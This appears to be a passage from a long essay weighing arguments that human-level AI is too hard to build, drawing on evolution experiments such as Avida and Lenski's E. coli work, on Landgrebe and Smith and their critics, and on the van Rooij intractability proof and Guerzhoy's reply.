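The simplest illustration, from the TalkOrigins Archive, is a bridge of three stones in a row. Someone lays a long stone across the top and then takes away the middle stone underneath. Removing any of the three remaining stones would now destroy the bridge. Yet the bridge was usable at every stage, because the middle stone gave support until the top stone could replace it.

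Parts can also change function. Two of the three small bones in a mammal's middle ear once belonged to the jaw joint of its distant ancestors. These bones were already useful for chewing, so selection could preserve them before they were useful for hearing.

Gene duplication is another common route. When a cell accidentally copies a gene, either copy can lose some of its functions without harm, as long as the other still has them. If each copy loses a different function, the organism needs both. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) describes how such dependence can arise without any benefit, using the example of a clock that gains a spare gear with its own power source. The spare gear does nothing until the central gear loses power, and after that the clock can't run without it.

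A mutation with little or no effect on survival can spread through a population by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Random changes are more likely to break a part than to restore it, so dependence between parts tends to accumulate. Once one part depends on another, selection removes organisms that lose either. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues compare this process to a ratchet.

But the clock already worked before it had the spare gear, so this route explains how a working system comes to need more parts but not how it first came to work.

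### Evolving a complex function in Avida

Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, tested whether a complex function could evolve from nothing. They used Avida, software in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing.

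A program could run faster by performing any of nine logic functions. The easiest doubled its speed, and the hardest, called EQU (for "equals"), multiplied it by 32. EQU compares two strings of 32 ones and zeros and marks every position where they match. To perform it, a program has to use Avida's only logic instruction at least five times, with other instructions moving data between those uses. The researchers then varied which functions earned a reward.

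| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations covered all 36 ways of leaving one or two of the eight simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved at least once in each case, so no particular simpler function was essential. But when none of the simpler functions was rewarded, EQU didn't evolve in any of 50 populations, even though they produced more variants on average (21.5 million, against 12.2 million when all nine functions were rewarded). That result is still compatible with a chance of up to about 6 per cent per population, so it doesn't prove that evolving EQU this way was impossible.

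Lenski and colleagues traced every mutation in one of the successful populations. The first program to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them eliminated that function. By Behe's definition, those 35 instructions formed an irreducibly complex system. The system could evolve anyway because 22 of the 35 were also necessary for simpler functions that the program could perform.

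Of the 111 mutational steps up to and including the first appearance of EQU, only 45 were beneficial, while 48 were neutral and 18 were harmful. The second-to-last step knocked out a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform it. In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

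A rough calculation shows how much the intermediate rewards matter. In principle, 16 new instructions were enough to turn the ancestor into a program that performs EQU. The chance that copying changes a given instruction into a particular other one is 0.0025/25, or one in 10,000. The chance of getting 16 specified changes in a single copy is therefore

(1/10,000)<sup>16</sup> = 10<sup>−64</sup>.

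If each change were useful on its own and spread before the next one occurred, the population would need only about 16 × 10,000 = 160,000 copies for all 16 to occur, not counting the time each took to spread. The first figure overstates the difficulty, because many different programs perform EQU and some useless changes survive by chance. Even so, none of the 50 populations without intermediate rewards evolved a program that performs EQU.

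A critic could say that Lenski and colleagues biased their experiment by rewarding useful stepping stones. They reply that evolutionary theory requires such stepping stones. That is a fair defence of the theory, but it limits what the experiment can show about AI. The researchers chose the functions and set the rewards, so they showed that complex functions can evolve where useful stages exist, but not that such stages exist on the way to intelligence.

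### A protein that became necessary

Finnigan and colleagues studied a real example in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012). Fungi have a molecular pump that acidifies compartments inside their cells. Part of the pump is a ring built from three kinds of protein, Vma3, Vma11 and Vma16. Zimmer explains in *Resurrecting evolution to solve an 800 million year old puzzle* that a fungus needs all three to survive.

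The researchers inferred the sequences of the ancient ring proteins from those of their modern descendants, built the corresponding genes and put them into yeast. The ancestral ring needed only two kinds of protein. In yeast that lacked all three modern kinds, the two ancient ones together restored growth under conditions where the cells need a working pump.

The gene for one of the two ancient proteins later duplicated, and its copies became Vma3 and Vma11. The original protein could do the work of both, but each copy lost a different surface for attaching to its neighbours. Each could then fit only some positions in the ring, so the pump needed both. Putting one historical mutation from each lineage into the ancestral protein was enough to reproduce this dependence.

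The ring gained a necessary part but no apparent new function. Saccharomyces Genome Database's *A Simpler Way to Evolve* (2012) notes that mutations destroy abilities much more often than they create them, so this kind of complexity should arise easily. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* reports at least eight other duplications that resemble the one in fungi, which suggests the change was not a fluke. In *A ratchet for protein complexity*, Doolittle (2012) cautions that nobody can rule out a subtle advantage, though he considers a neutral explanation the best default.

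The experiment undermines the inference from "every part is necessary" to "the system could never have worked with fewer parts". It is weaker evidence about how the pump began, because even the ancestral ring was part of a working pump. The Avida experiment goes further because a new function appeared, but only when simpler functions were rewarded.

### Does intelligence have useful intermediate stages?

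A search can therefore reach an irreducibly complex system if there are useful stages along the way. Some steps can be neutral or even harmful, but the search fails if it has to go through a long stretch without any reward.

Animal nervous systems provide many useful stages, from the jellyfish's nerve net to the brains of crows and octopuses, and human ancestors provide later ones. Stone tools are more than two million years older than our species, and brains in our lineage roughly tripled in size over about three million years. Large brains use a lot of energy, so selection is unlikely to have favoured the intermediate sizes if they had brought no benefit. Fossils cannot show whether language also developed through useful stages, so its evolution could still have involved an all-or-nothing step.

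Brain injuries provide evidence about whether intelligence is irreducible. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but he could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests. Some people with severe language loss can still do arithmetic and reason about causes. Losing a major ability evidently does not always destroy the rest. However, these people had developed with intact brains, and an intelligent mind may need memory or language to develop even if parts of it can later work without them.

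In AI, engineers decide what to reward. They can fund a component that has no use yet and keep it for decades, whereas evolution keeps a useless part only by chance. But engineers still have to recognise progress, and a useful system, such as a chess program, is not always a step towards general intelligence. In Avida, the simpler functions helped because they shared instructions with EQU. The equivalent evidence in AI would be components that researchers developed for one ability and reused for many others, such as networks trained to predict text.

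Bilokon, in an essay he describes as lighthearted, claims that neural networks contain no irreducible complexity. A single perceptron, the simplest artificial neuron, already computes something, and so does the larger network formed by adding more of them. This is true of a network's structure, but it doesn't settle whether general intelligence is irreducibly complex. Every program in Avida also computed something from the start, and that did not help the 50 populations that could earn rewards only for EQU.

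Yampolskiy (2016), in *On the Origin of Samples*, considers a more general reason for optimism. He asks whether biology contains designs that evolution cannot reach because every neighbouring design is worse, and leaves the question open. With billions of letters of DNA that can change, it seems unlikely that every route to a good design is blocked. He compares this with training neural networks, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. Networks with millions of adjustable connections seem to get stuck less often than expected, because some small change usually still leads to improvement.

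That argument applies to traps, but the objection from irreducible complexity is about plateaus, where no small change affects the reward, so a search has many possible directions and no information about which is best. The ancestor in Avida had 1,250 possible single-instruction substitutions, and no single mutation could produce even the easiest logic function.

AI research would appear to be on such a plateau if scores on separate abilities kept rising for many years while performance on work that combines them stayed at zero. The same would be true if each new ability had to be built from scratch, or if systems with more of the supposed components were no more useful than systems with fewer.

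The first of these needs careful measurement, because an all-or-nothing test can hide steady progress. Suppose a system must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

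Scoring only completed tasks would show almost no change and then a sudden leap, even though scoring each step would show improvement throughout. Scores of zero on the whole task are therefore evidence of a plateau only if finer measurements don't improve either. Finding that an advanced system fails when it loses any one component would not be evidence of a plateau, since the same was true of EQU.

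### The objection that the brain is too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) make a different objection, which is easy to confuse with irreducible complexity. They argue that the brain is too complex for anyone to model, whether or not it could survive the loss of a part. A system can have either property without the other. For example, a mousetrap is irreducibly complex but easy to model, and the weather is very hard to model but would continue without any one cloud.

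In paraphrase, their argument is:

1. Human-level AI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build it is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Such models are impossible for complex systems.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
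6. So human-level AI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that human-level AI will never be possible, and they compare it to a perpetual motion machine. They also deny that engineers could ever match even the general intelligence of a crow. If they are right, the number of times evolution produced clever animals wouldn't matter, because the obstacle would be entirely one of engineering.

The argument is valid, so a critic must reject a premise. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, challenges the fourth premise first. He distinguishes between having no known method for modelling complex systems and proving that no method could exist. Mathematicians have proofs of the second kind, such as the proof that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. Rapaport finds no comparable proof in Landgrebe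 and Smith's book. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to support the view that the necessary mathematics will never exist, but even great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover.

He also rejects the second premise. An emulation reproduces how a system works inside, but human-level AI only has to achieve similar results, which it could do by other means. It has to fall within the range of human ability, not match any particular brain.

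A model does not have to be perfect either. Rapaport points out that people act on incomplete knowledge of the world and make mistakes, yet nobody concludes that they lack intelligence. Engineers also build things they cannot fully analyse, such as steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves give as examples of systems that resist exact modelling.

Natural selection produced brains without modelling anything, which is also reason to doubt that building a mind requires a predictive model of one. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that evolution worked with living cells, which engineers cannot make from scratch, but they would then need to show that intelligence requires living cells.

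As Rapaport quotes them, Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. Programs trained on huge amounts of text now converse on almost any subject. This counts against that claim but doesn't refute the whole argument, because fluent conversation may fall short of what Landgrebe and Smith mean by mastering language. In 2024, Rapaport denied that such programs really understand language and doubted that statistical learning alone would produce human-level AI.

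The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already criticised a broader family of appeals to the brain's complexity in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). The usual argument is that the brain has some property that seems important, nobody knows how to give it to a machine, and evolution took a long time to produce it, so powerful AI must be far away. Someone in the late nineteenth century could have made the same argument about birds and flying machines. Birds flap, regrow feathers and soar for long distances without flapping, and nobody understood how they soared. The Wright brothers still flew in 1903, in a machine that lacked many of a bird's abilities.

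Kokotajlo argues that evolution would have made the brain complicated even if a much simpler design could do the same job. A brain ten times larger would use far more energy and make birth harder, so selection favours intricate ways of getting more out of a small one. A longer childhood would provide more experience to learn from but also more chances to die, so selection builds in instincts instead. Engineers can often just make a machine larger and train it for longer. The brain would look equally complex whether human-level AI was easy or hard to build, so its complexity is almost no evidence either way.

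Kokotajlo accepted that a better version of the argument could work. It would have to show that AI needs a particular property of the brain, and that engineers will not be able to provide it soon after they can build and train large enough systems. His example was learning from little data, which people do much better than the AI systems of 2021 did. An AI that learned too slowly might be unable to run a company, because the world would change before it had enough experience. He found this argument reasonable but was not convinced, partly because he had not checked its claims. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aircraft needed a bird's energy efficiency.

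Kokotajlo's essay is about how soon powerful AI might arrive, not whether it is possible, so it does not directly refute Landgrebe and Smith. They try to show that AI needs a specific property by arguing that emulating the brain is the only way to build it. Kokotajlo's comparison with birds makes that premise harder to believe, because aircraft fly without emulating birds.

But flight is a single case, and it is famous because it succeeded. Kokotajlo's best evidence is a graph of engine power-to-weight ratios, which shows that powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched bird muscle. He calls the precedent weak evidence for AI and would like a wider study of attempts to build things with an obvious biological counterpart.

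## The objection from an unlikely combination of traits

The constellation objection is that human intelligence could have been a fluke even if every stage on the way to it was useful. Dolphins have large brains, monkeys have grasping hands and elephants have long childhoods, but perhaps only a species with all of these traits and several others can reach human-level intelligence. Each trait could be fairly common while the full set is extraordinarily rare. If so, the repeated evolution of the separate traits does not show that human intelligence was easy to evolve.

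The proposed traits come from several authors, none of whom defends the whole list. In *Paleontological Tests* (2007), Lineweaver points to hands and life on land, because an animal that lives underwater without hands may be unable to build a radio telescope, however large its brain. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr emphasised large brains and helpless infants. In *Can SETI Succeed?* (1995), he cites a suggestion that our ancestors had to leave the trees completely before their brains could reach modern size, because only then were mothers' arms free to carry babies whose brains were still growing. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar argues that living in large groups favoured large brains, and the primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking over fire provided the energy for them. Many authors add language.

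### Simpson and Mayr on the odds

The objection comes from a debate about extraterrestrials. In *The Nonprevalence of Humanoids*, Simpson (1964) multiplied four probabilities: that suitable planets exist, that life arises on them, that it evolves in a predictable way, and that it eventually leads to humanoids. He thought the first was fair and the last almost negligible, so the product was close to zero.

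Simpson, a palaeontologist, defined a humanoid as any organism with intelligence comparable to ours, whatever its anatomy. But to argue that humanoids are improbable, he said that another planet could duplicate *man* only if its history matched Earth's in all essentials. Such a match is certainly improbable, and our species could not evolve again without it, but it isn't obviously necessary for something equally intelligent to evolve.

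Mayr estimated that as many as 50 billion species may have existed, assuming 30 million living species and an average species lifespan of about 100,000 years. Eyes had evolved dozens of times, but only one of those species founded a civilisation. He attributed this to "a complex combination of rare, favorable circumstances". He also allowed for another explanation, that natural selection does not favour high intelligence at all, since millions of species get along without it.

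The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that Mayr should have counted planets instead of species, in an exchange that The Planetary Society later reprinted (Mayr and Sagan (1996), in *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan*). If each species has a one in 50 billion chance of founding a civilisation, a planet with 50 billion species will produce one on average. By the Poisson formula, its chance of producing at least one is 1 − e<sup>−1</sup>, or 63 per cent. So Mayr's frequency, taken at face value, implies that most planets like Earth produce a civilisation.

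Sagan's conclusion does not follow either, because observers will always find at least one success in their own planet's history. He admitted that extrapolating from one planet might be improper, but said that Mayr's argument would then fail too. The number of species is also a poor measure of how many chances evolution had, because most of the 50 billion were organisms such as bacteria and insects, which were far from human-level intelligence.

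Mayr also listed eight conditions for finding extraterrestrials and judged six of them improbable. Without giving any numbers, he multiplied the six into "an improbability of astronomic dimensions". Three of the six concern whether a civilisation can exchange signals and how long it lasts, so they are irrelevant to how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

### How the odds depend on the assumptions

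Suppose human-level intelligence requires ten traits, each with a one in ten chance of being present in any given trial. If the traits are independent and must all appear in the same trial, the chance of getting all ten is (1/10)<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. If each trial is a million years in the history of one lineage, the average wait would be 10<sup>16</sup> years, more than 700,000 times the age of the universe.

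The next table changes the assumptions.

| Assumption | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent traits, all in the same trial | (1/10)<sup>10</sup> | 1 trial in 10 billion |
| The same, but a million different sets of ten traits would do | 10<sup>6</sup> × 10<sup>−10</sup> | About 1 trial in 10,000 |
| After the first trait, each further one is present half the time | 1/10 × (1/2)<sup>9</sup> | 1 trial in 5,120 |
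| Traits disappear only as often as they appear | (1/2)<sup>10</sup> | 1 trial in 1,024 |
| The lineage keeps every trait, and they come in a fixed order | 10 × 10 | 100 trials on average |
| The lineage keeps every trait, and they come in any order | Longest of ten overlapping waits | About 28 trials on average |

At a million years per trial, 100 trials take 100 million years, well within Earth's history. Imperfect retention can still make a large difference. If a missing trait has a one in ten chance of appearing in each trial, and an existing trait has a one in ten chance of disappearing, each trait is present half the time in the long run. The original figure of one in ten billion implies that an existing trait disappears before the next trial nine times out of ten.

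The objection therefore needs four assumptions to reach a figure like one in ten billion:

- **Independence:** having one trait does not make the others more likely.
- **Simultaneity:** all the traits have to appear at once.
- **No retention:** a lineage soon loses any trait that appears without the others.
- **A single acceptable combination:** no other set of traits would produce the same level of intelligence.

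### Comparing the assumptions with the record

The proposed traits are not independent. A large brain takes a long time to grow, which favours a long childhood, and a long childhood requires adult care. Other traits conflict. The ancestors of dolphins had legs, but life in the sea favoured flippers, which cannot grasp tools. Multiplying the traits' separate frequencies can therefore make a combination look rarer or more common than it is.

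The next table shows how often seven of the proposed traits occur together, using rough judgments about living animals.

| Animals | Grasping limb | Large brain | Complex social life | Long childhood | Life on land | Language | Control of fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chimpanzees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Elephants | Trunk | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
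| Crows | Beak and feet | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Dolphins | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Octopuses | Arms | Yes | Mostly no | No | No | No | No |

Elephants have all five of the widespread traits, and they evolved their large brains separately from us. They lack language and the use of fire, which only humans have. The record therefore doesn't fit the idea of a rare combination of common traits very well, because the common traits have occurred together more than once. Most of what needs explaining is how language and the use of fire evolved. *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial* (2018) notes that some researchers report symbolic communication in other animals, but that these reports are controversial.

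Lineweaver would object that elephants are weak evidence, because all mammals inherited a brain and about 500 million years of genetic machinery for modifying it. Elephants show that the five traits can easily come together in mammals, but they don't show that the same is true of life with a different history.

The traits appeared at different times in our own lineage. Vertebrates came onto land more than 350 million years ago, and primates had grasping hands more than 50 million years ago. Our ancestors walked upright at least four million years ago and were making stone tools by about three million years ago. The oldest widely accepted traces of people using fire are about a million years old.

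Most of these traits also lasted, because they were useful without the others. Primates used their hands to climb and feed long before anyone made a stone tool. But lineages do lose traits whose drawbacks come to outweigh their benefits. Whales lost their hind legs, and an extinct relative of goats that lived on Majorca, where it had no predators, evolved a much smaller brain than its mainland relatives.

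Simpson's argument depends most on the assumption that only one combination of traits would work. Sagan replied that there might be many routes to a creature that could build a radio telescope, each unlikely but together quite likely. Lineweaver answers that only one species on Earth fits Sagan's category, and that it makes little sense to expect distant aliens to fit it when none of our closest relatives do. Octopuses and crows show that very different bodies can support problem solving, but no known animal has reached human level by another route. The number of alternatives, set at a million in the calculation, could be a billion or only one.

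In an exchange reported by Scientific American, the biologist Richard Dawkins accepts that humanoids are fairly improbable, since otherwise they should have evolved more than once on Earth. But he objects to concluding from this that they are too improbable to have evolved twice in the universe.

### Where the objection is still strong

Some traits can spread only after another is in place. Controlling fire requires limbs that can handle burning wood, and a word is of little use until others can understand it. This order is a problem only if lineages tend to lose the earlier trait before the later one appears.

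Suppose the earlier trait lasts ten trials on average, and the later trait has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading in each of those trials. Then only about 1 in 100 appearances of the earlier trait would lead to the later one. Two such dependencies in a row would reduce that to about 1 in 10,000.

Mayr's dates for the human brain may fit this pattern. He estimated that our lineage split from that of chimpanzees about five million years ago and that the modern brain appeared less than 300,000 years ago, in the last 6 per cent of that time. We would expect such a late date if rapid growth had to wait for another trait. But brains had been growing for most of the previous three million years, so there was no single moment when the missing trait must have arrived.

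In The Conversation, the palaeontologist Nick Longrich gives a version that avoids several of the doubtful assumptions. He imagines a chain of seven innovations: life, photosynthesis, complex cells, sex, complex animals, skeletons and intelligence. If each has a 10 per cent chance of evolving, intelligence evolves on one habitable world in 10 million. If each has a 1 per cent chance, it evolves on one in 100 trillion.

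Longrich says that the later innovations depended on the earlier ones, so each percentage is best read as the chance of a step once the previous steps have happened. His argument doesn't require the innovations to appear simultaneously, and it allows a lineage to keep everything it gains, so the fact that evolution accumulates traits doesn't refute it.

The argument's weakness is its percentages, which Longrich chose for illustration. If each step has a 50 per cent chance, one world in 128 completes all seven, and at 90 per cent almost one in two does. He argues that the chances are low because each innovation evolved only once and took a long time, but a single origin is compatible with almost any probability, and slow changes in Earth's surface may explain much of the delay. He also assumes that every route passes through the same seven steps. Octopuses solve problems without a bony skeleton,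 so that step seems necessary for humans but not for intelligence.

### A rare innovation in the laboratory

A long-running experiment with the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has measured how much one innovation can depend on earlier changes. Richard Lenski founded twelve populations from the same strain in 1988. Every day, researchers move a sample of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose and much more citrate. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, so the populations had a large supply of food that they could not use.

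Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) reported in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation in an experimental population of Escherichia coli* that for more than 30,000 generations, none of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate. By generation 31,500, one had. One success in twelve is compatible with a chance of about 0.2 to 38 per cent per population, so we can't tell from this count alone how improbable the change was.

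The laboratory had frozen samples at regular intervals, so the researchers could restart evolution from different points in the successful population's history. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells grown from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. Bacteria from later samples were significantly more likely to evolve the ability. Blount and colleagues concluded that at least one earlier mutation, present by generation 20,000, had made citrate use more likely to evolve.

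*E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it normally uses the gene only when there is no oxygen. The decisive mutation was an accidental duplication that placed a copy of the gene next to a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. Further mutations then improved growth on citrate.

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) challenged the idea that this was a rare event. They grew *E. coli* with citrate as the main or only source of food, so that any cell able to use it had a large advantage. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some in as few as 12 generations. Strains without the gene for the citrate transporter produced none. Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the innovation had been rare in Lenski's experiment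 only because of its conditions.

This shows that *E. coli* can evolve the ability quickly under strong selection. But the difference between the early and late samples remains, since Blount and colleagues had tested both under comparable conditions. Selecting directly for citrate use may make the ability easy to evolve, even though it is very hard to evolve when the bacteria are mainly competing for glucose.

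*Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment is contingent on maintaining adaptive potential until competition subsides* (Leon et al., 2018) helps explain the delay. Leon and colleagues put the first citrate mutation into bacteria from different points in the population's history. It was slightly beneficial in the original ancestor, but mutations that improved growth on glucose were more beneficial and would have outcompeted it. Some later bacteria had changed in ways that made the citrate mutation harmful. It became beneficial again only after further changes, when there was less competition from other mutations.

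These results support part of the objection, because the innovation depended on earlier changes and on the right timing. They also undermine the usual inference that a rare trait is hard to evolve. The same species evolved the same ability in only one of twelve populations over 31,500 generations, but dozens of times under different selection. Biologists who had seen only the first result could easily have mistaken weak selection for an extraordinarily improbable mutation. Intelligence could likewise have evolved once because few animals would benefit enough from it, as Mayr himself allowed. But citrate use required only a few mutations and an existing gene, so we cannot infer from it how many changes human intelligence needed.

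### Is learning human behaviour computationally intractable?

The objection can also be applied directly to machines. Programs that behave like people might be so rare among all possible programs that no realistic search could find one. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove something close to this. The paper accepts that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. But it claims that finding one by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data needed grows so fast that the task soon becomes impossible in practice.

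A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million, while one that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> needs about 10<sup>30</sup>.

The proof concerns a hypothetical engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution of situations and human behaviours. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program no longer than a limit *K* that responds to situations described by *n* binary digits.

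The standard for success is very low. If *B* is the set of possible behaviours and *B<sub>s</sub>* is the set of human-like ones in situation *s*, picking at random succeeds with probability |*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*|. With ten possible behaviours, two of them human-like, that is 20 per cent. Dr Ingenia's program only has to choose a human-like behaviour with probability at least

|*B<sub>s</sub>*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

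where ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than some power of 1/*n*. Her method does not even have to find such a program every time.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given sample binary strings, each labelled 0 or 1, the task is to determine whether a short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

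Van Rooij and colleagues then reason as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast method that solves her learning problem.
2. Give the method samples from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the programs it produces on new samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no such program.
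5. This would be a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which is intractable, so Dr Ingenia's method cannot exist.

In this argument, any program that beats chance is acceptable, whereas Simpson's assumes a single acceptable result. Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building human-like cognition one piece at a time. If engineers could both make the pieces and combine them quickly, they would have a fast way to make the whole, which the theorem supposedly rules out. Keeping each success would therefore not help engineers the way it does in evolution.

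Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the second step contains a mistake. Dr Ingenia's method only has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof requires it to work on the samples in any Perfect-vs-Chance problem, which may look nothing like human behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that has a short program behind it. Computer scientists already knew that, and it does not imply that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable patterns.

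He supports this with a *reductio*, showing that the same reasoning leads to an absurd conclusion. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would even apply to the trivial task of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above a threshold.

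Van Rooij has stressed that the proof does not allow completely arbitrary data, because a fast process must be able to generate the samples. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction is far too weak. It still allows data produced by cryptographic functions, which are designed to be unpredictable, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. A defender could say that people can carry out any algorithm, including a cryptographic one. Guerzhoy answers that human working memory is limited, and that people usually write down intermediate steps, which might make the behaviour easier to learn if the data include them.

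Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands but, as he acknowledges, it does not show that the conclusion is false. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn, and account for inductive biases, the built-in assumptions that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. For instance, networks designed for images learn natural photographs much more easily than a method with no such assumptions.

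Van Rooij and colleagues expect AI systems to look human-like in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, and they say current systems do not meet even the theorem's low standard. The second claim is hard to accept, because language models predict how people continue a text far better than chance. But the theorem is about how difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so no performance at a fixed size can strictly refute it.

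Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also dismiss rising test scores, arguing that training data often contain the test questions, that some tests are badly constructed, and that developers optimise their systems for the tests. These are good reasons to distrust particular scores, but not to think that machines cannot learn human behaviour. They base that conclusion on their earlier claim that nobody can adequately model complex systems, which they apply to behaviour in open-ended environments, where past data may be a poor guide to the future.

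Children's ability to learn human behaviour is a better reason to doubt that it is unlearnable. Every child acquires most of it within about twenty years, from far fewer examples than Dr Ingenia could draw. Children can do this because they are born with brains suited to the task, so at least one set of inductive biases works. Natural selection produced those biases without access to any examples of human behaviour. Simpson and Mayr were already arguing about whether this took extraordinary luck, and a theorem about learning from arbitrary data cannot settle that question.

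## From what evolution did to what engineers can do

Even if human intelligence evolved without extraordinary luck, engineers might be unable to build it. The argument from problem difficulty therefore depends on the premise that what was not hard for evolution is not extremely difficult for engineers. But something "not hard" for evolution could still have taken a billion years and an enormous number of animals.

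C4 photosynthesis is a useful test of the premise. It evolved more than 60 times, so it was clearly not hard for evolution. Since 2008 an international group of laboratories has been trying to build it into rice to raise yields. By the mid-2020s the group had moved parts of the pathway into rice but had not produced a plant that relies on it. More than 15 years without success does not show that the task is extremely difficult, so this case does not refute the premise. But the number of times C4 evolved did not indicate how long engineers would need to build it.

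### Two ways of searching

Evolution could test a very large number of designs at once. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive today, each a test of a slightly different design. The real world provided the surroundings for these tests, whereas an engineer who tests simulated animals also needs computing power to simulate their surroundings.

However, most of this effort went into things other than intelligence. The chemistry that powers cells had to evolve, while engineers can plug a computer into the mains. Immune systems and parasites kept evolving in response to each other, which did nothing for intelligence. Mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Where most animals died young, they had little time to benefit from learning, so selection for it was weak. Engineers can select directly for intelligence, set gradually harder tests and abandon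 a design that has stopped improving. Shulman and Bostrom thought that such advantages could reduce the effort needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and found no good way to narrow this down.

Engineers also have gradient methods for training neural networks. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a tiny change in each of a network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, would affect its error, at only a few times the cost of running the network once. Every parameter then moves slightly in the direction that helps. Mutation has no such information. In a network with *N* parameters, a small random step changes the error on average by only about

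√(2 / (π*N*))

times as much as a gradient step of the same length, and half the time it makes the error worse. With a trillion parameters, the factor is less than one in a million. Evolution partly makes up for this by testing many variants at once and combining good ones through sex. Gradient methods also need an error that responds to small changes, so they are no help on a plateau without intermediate rewards.

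In 2021, Hannun reported that evolutionary algorithms had brought only limited improvements to the best machine learning systems, and that human designs usually performed better. He still recommended investing more in these algorithms, because biological evolution had about a billion times as long to work as a child has to learn. The large gains since then have come mostly from networks that people designed and trained with gradients.

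Evolution's search may still have been richer than engineers' in the variety of brain designs it tested. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 dialogue with fellow AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that people have only a few, which are not very impressive. Evolution found such ideas by varying brains in many ways at once and testing how well each design learned over an animal's life. Training one large system can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so engineers try few designs at full scale and cannot easily copy this test.

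### What engineers have reproduced

Engineers have had mixed success in reproducing evolved functions. The table covers five well-known cases, and the times depend on what one counts as the start.

| Function | Result | Means | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | Matched for speed, range and load, but not for agility or self-repair | Fixed wings and engines | 104 years, from George Cayley's fixed-wing design of 1799 to the Wright brothers |
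| Sonar | Matched for range, but not for finding objects buried in mud | Electrically produced pulses of sound | About 6 years, from the first patents in 1912 to the detection of submarines |
| Vision | Matched for forming images and largely for naming objects in photographs | Lenses and film, later neural networks | About 50 years for naming objects, from 1966 |
| Photosynthesis | Exceeded for capturing energy, but making fuel works only on a small scale | Silicon cells and chemical catalysts | 115 years to a practical solar cell in 1954; work on fuel continues |
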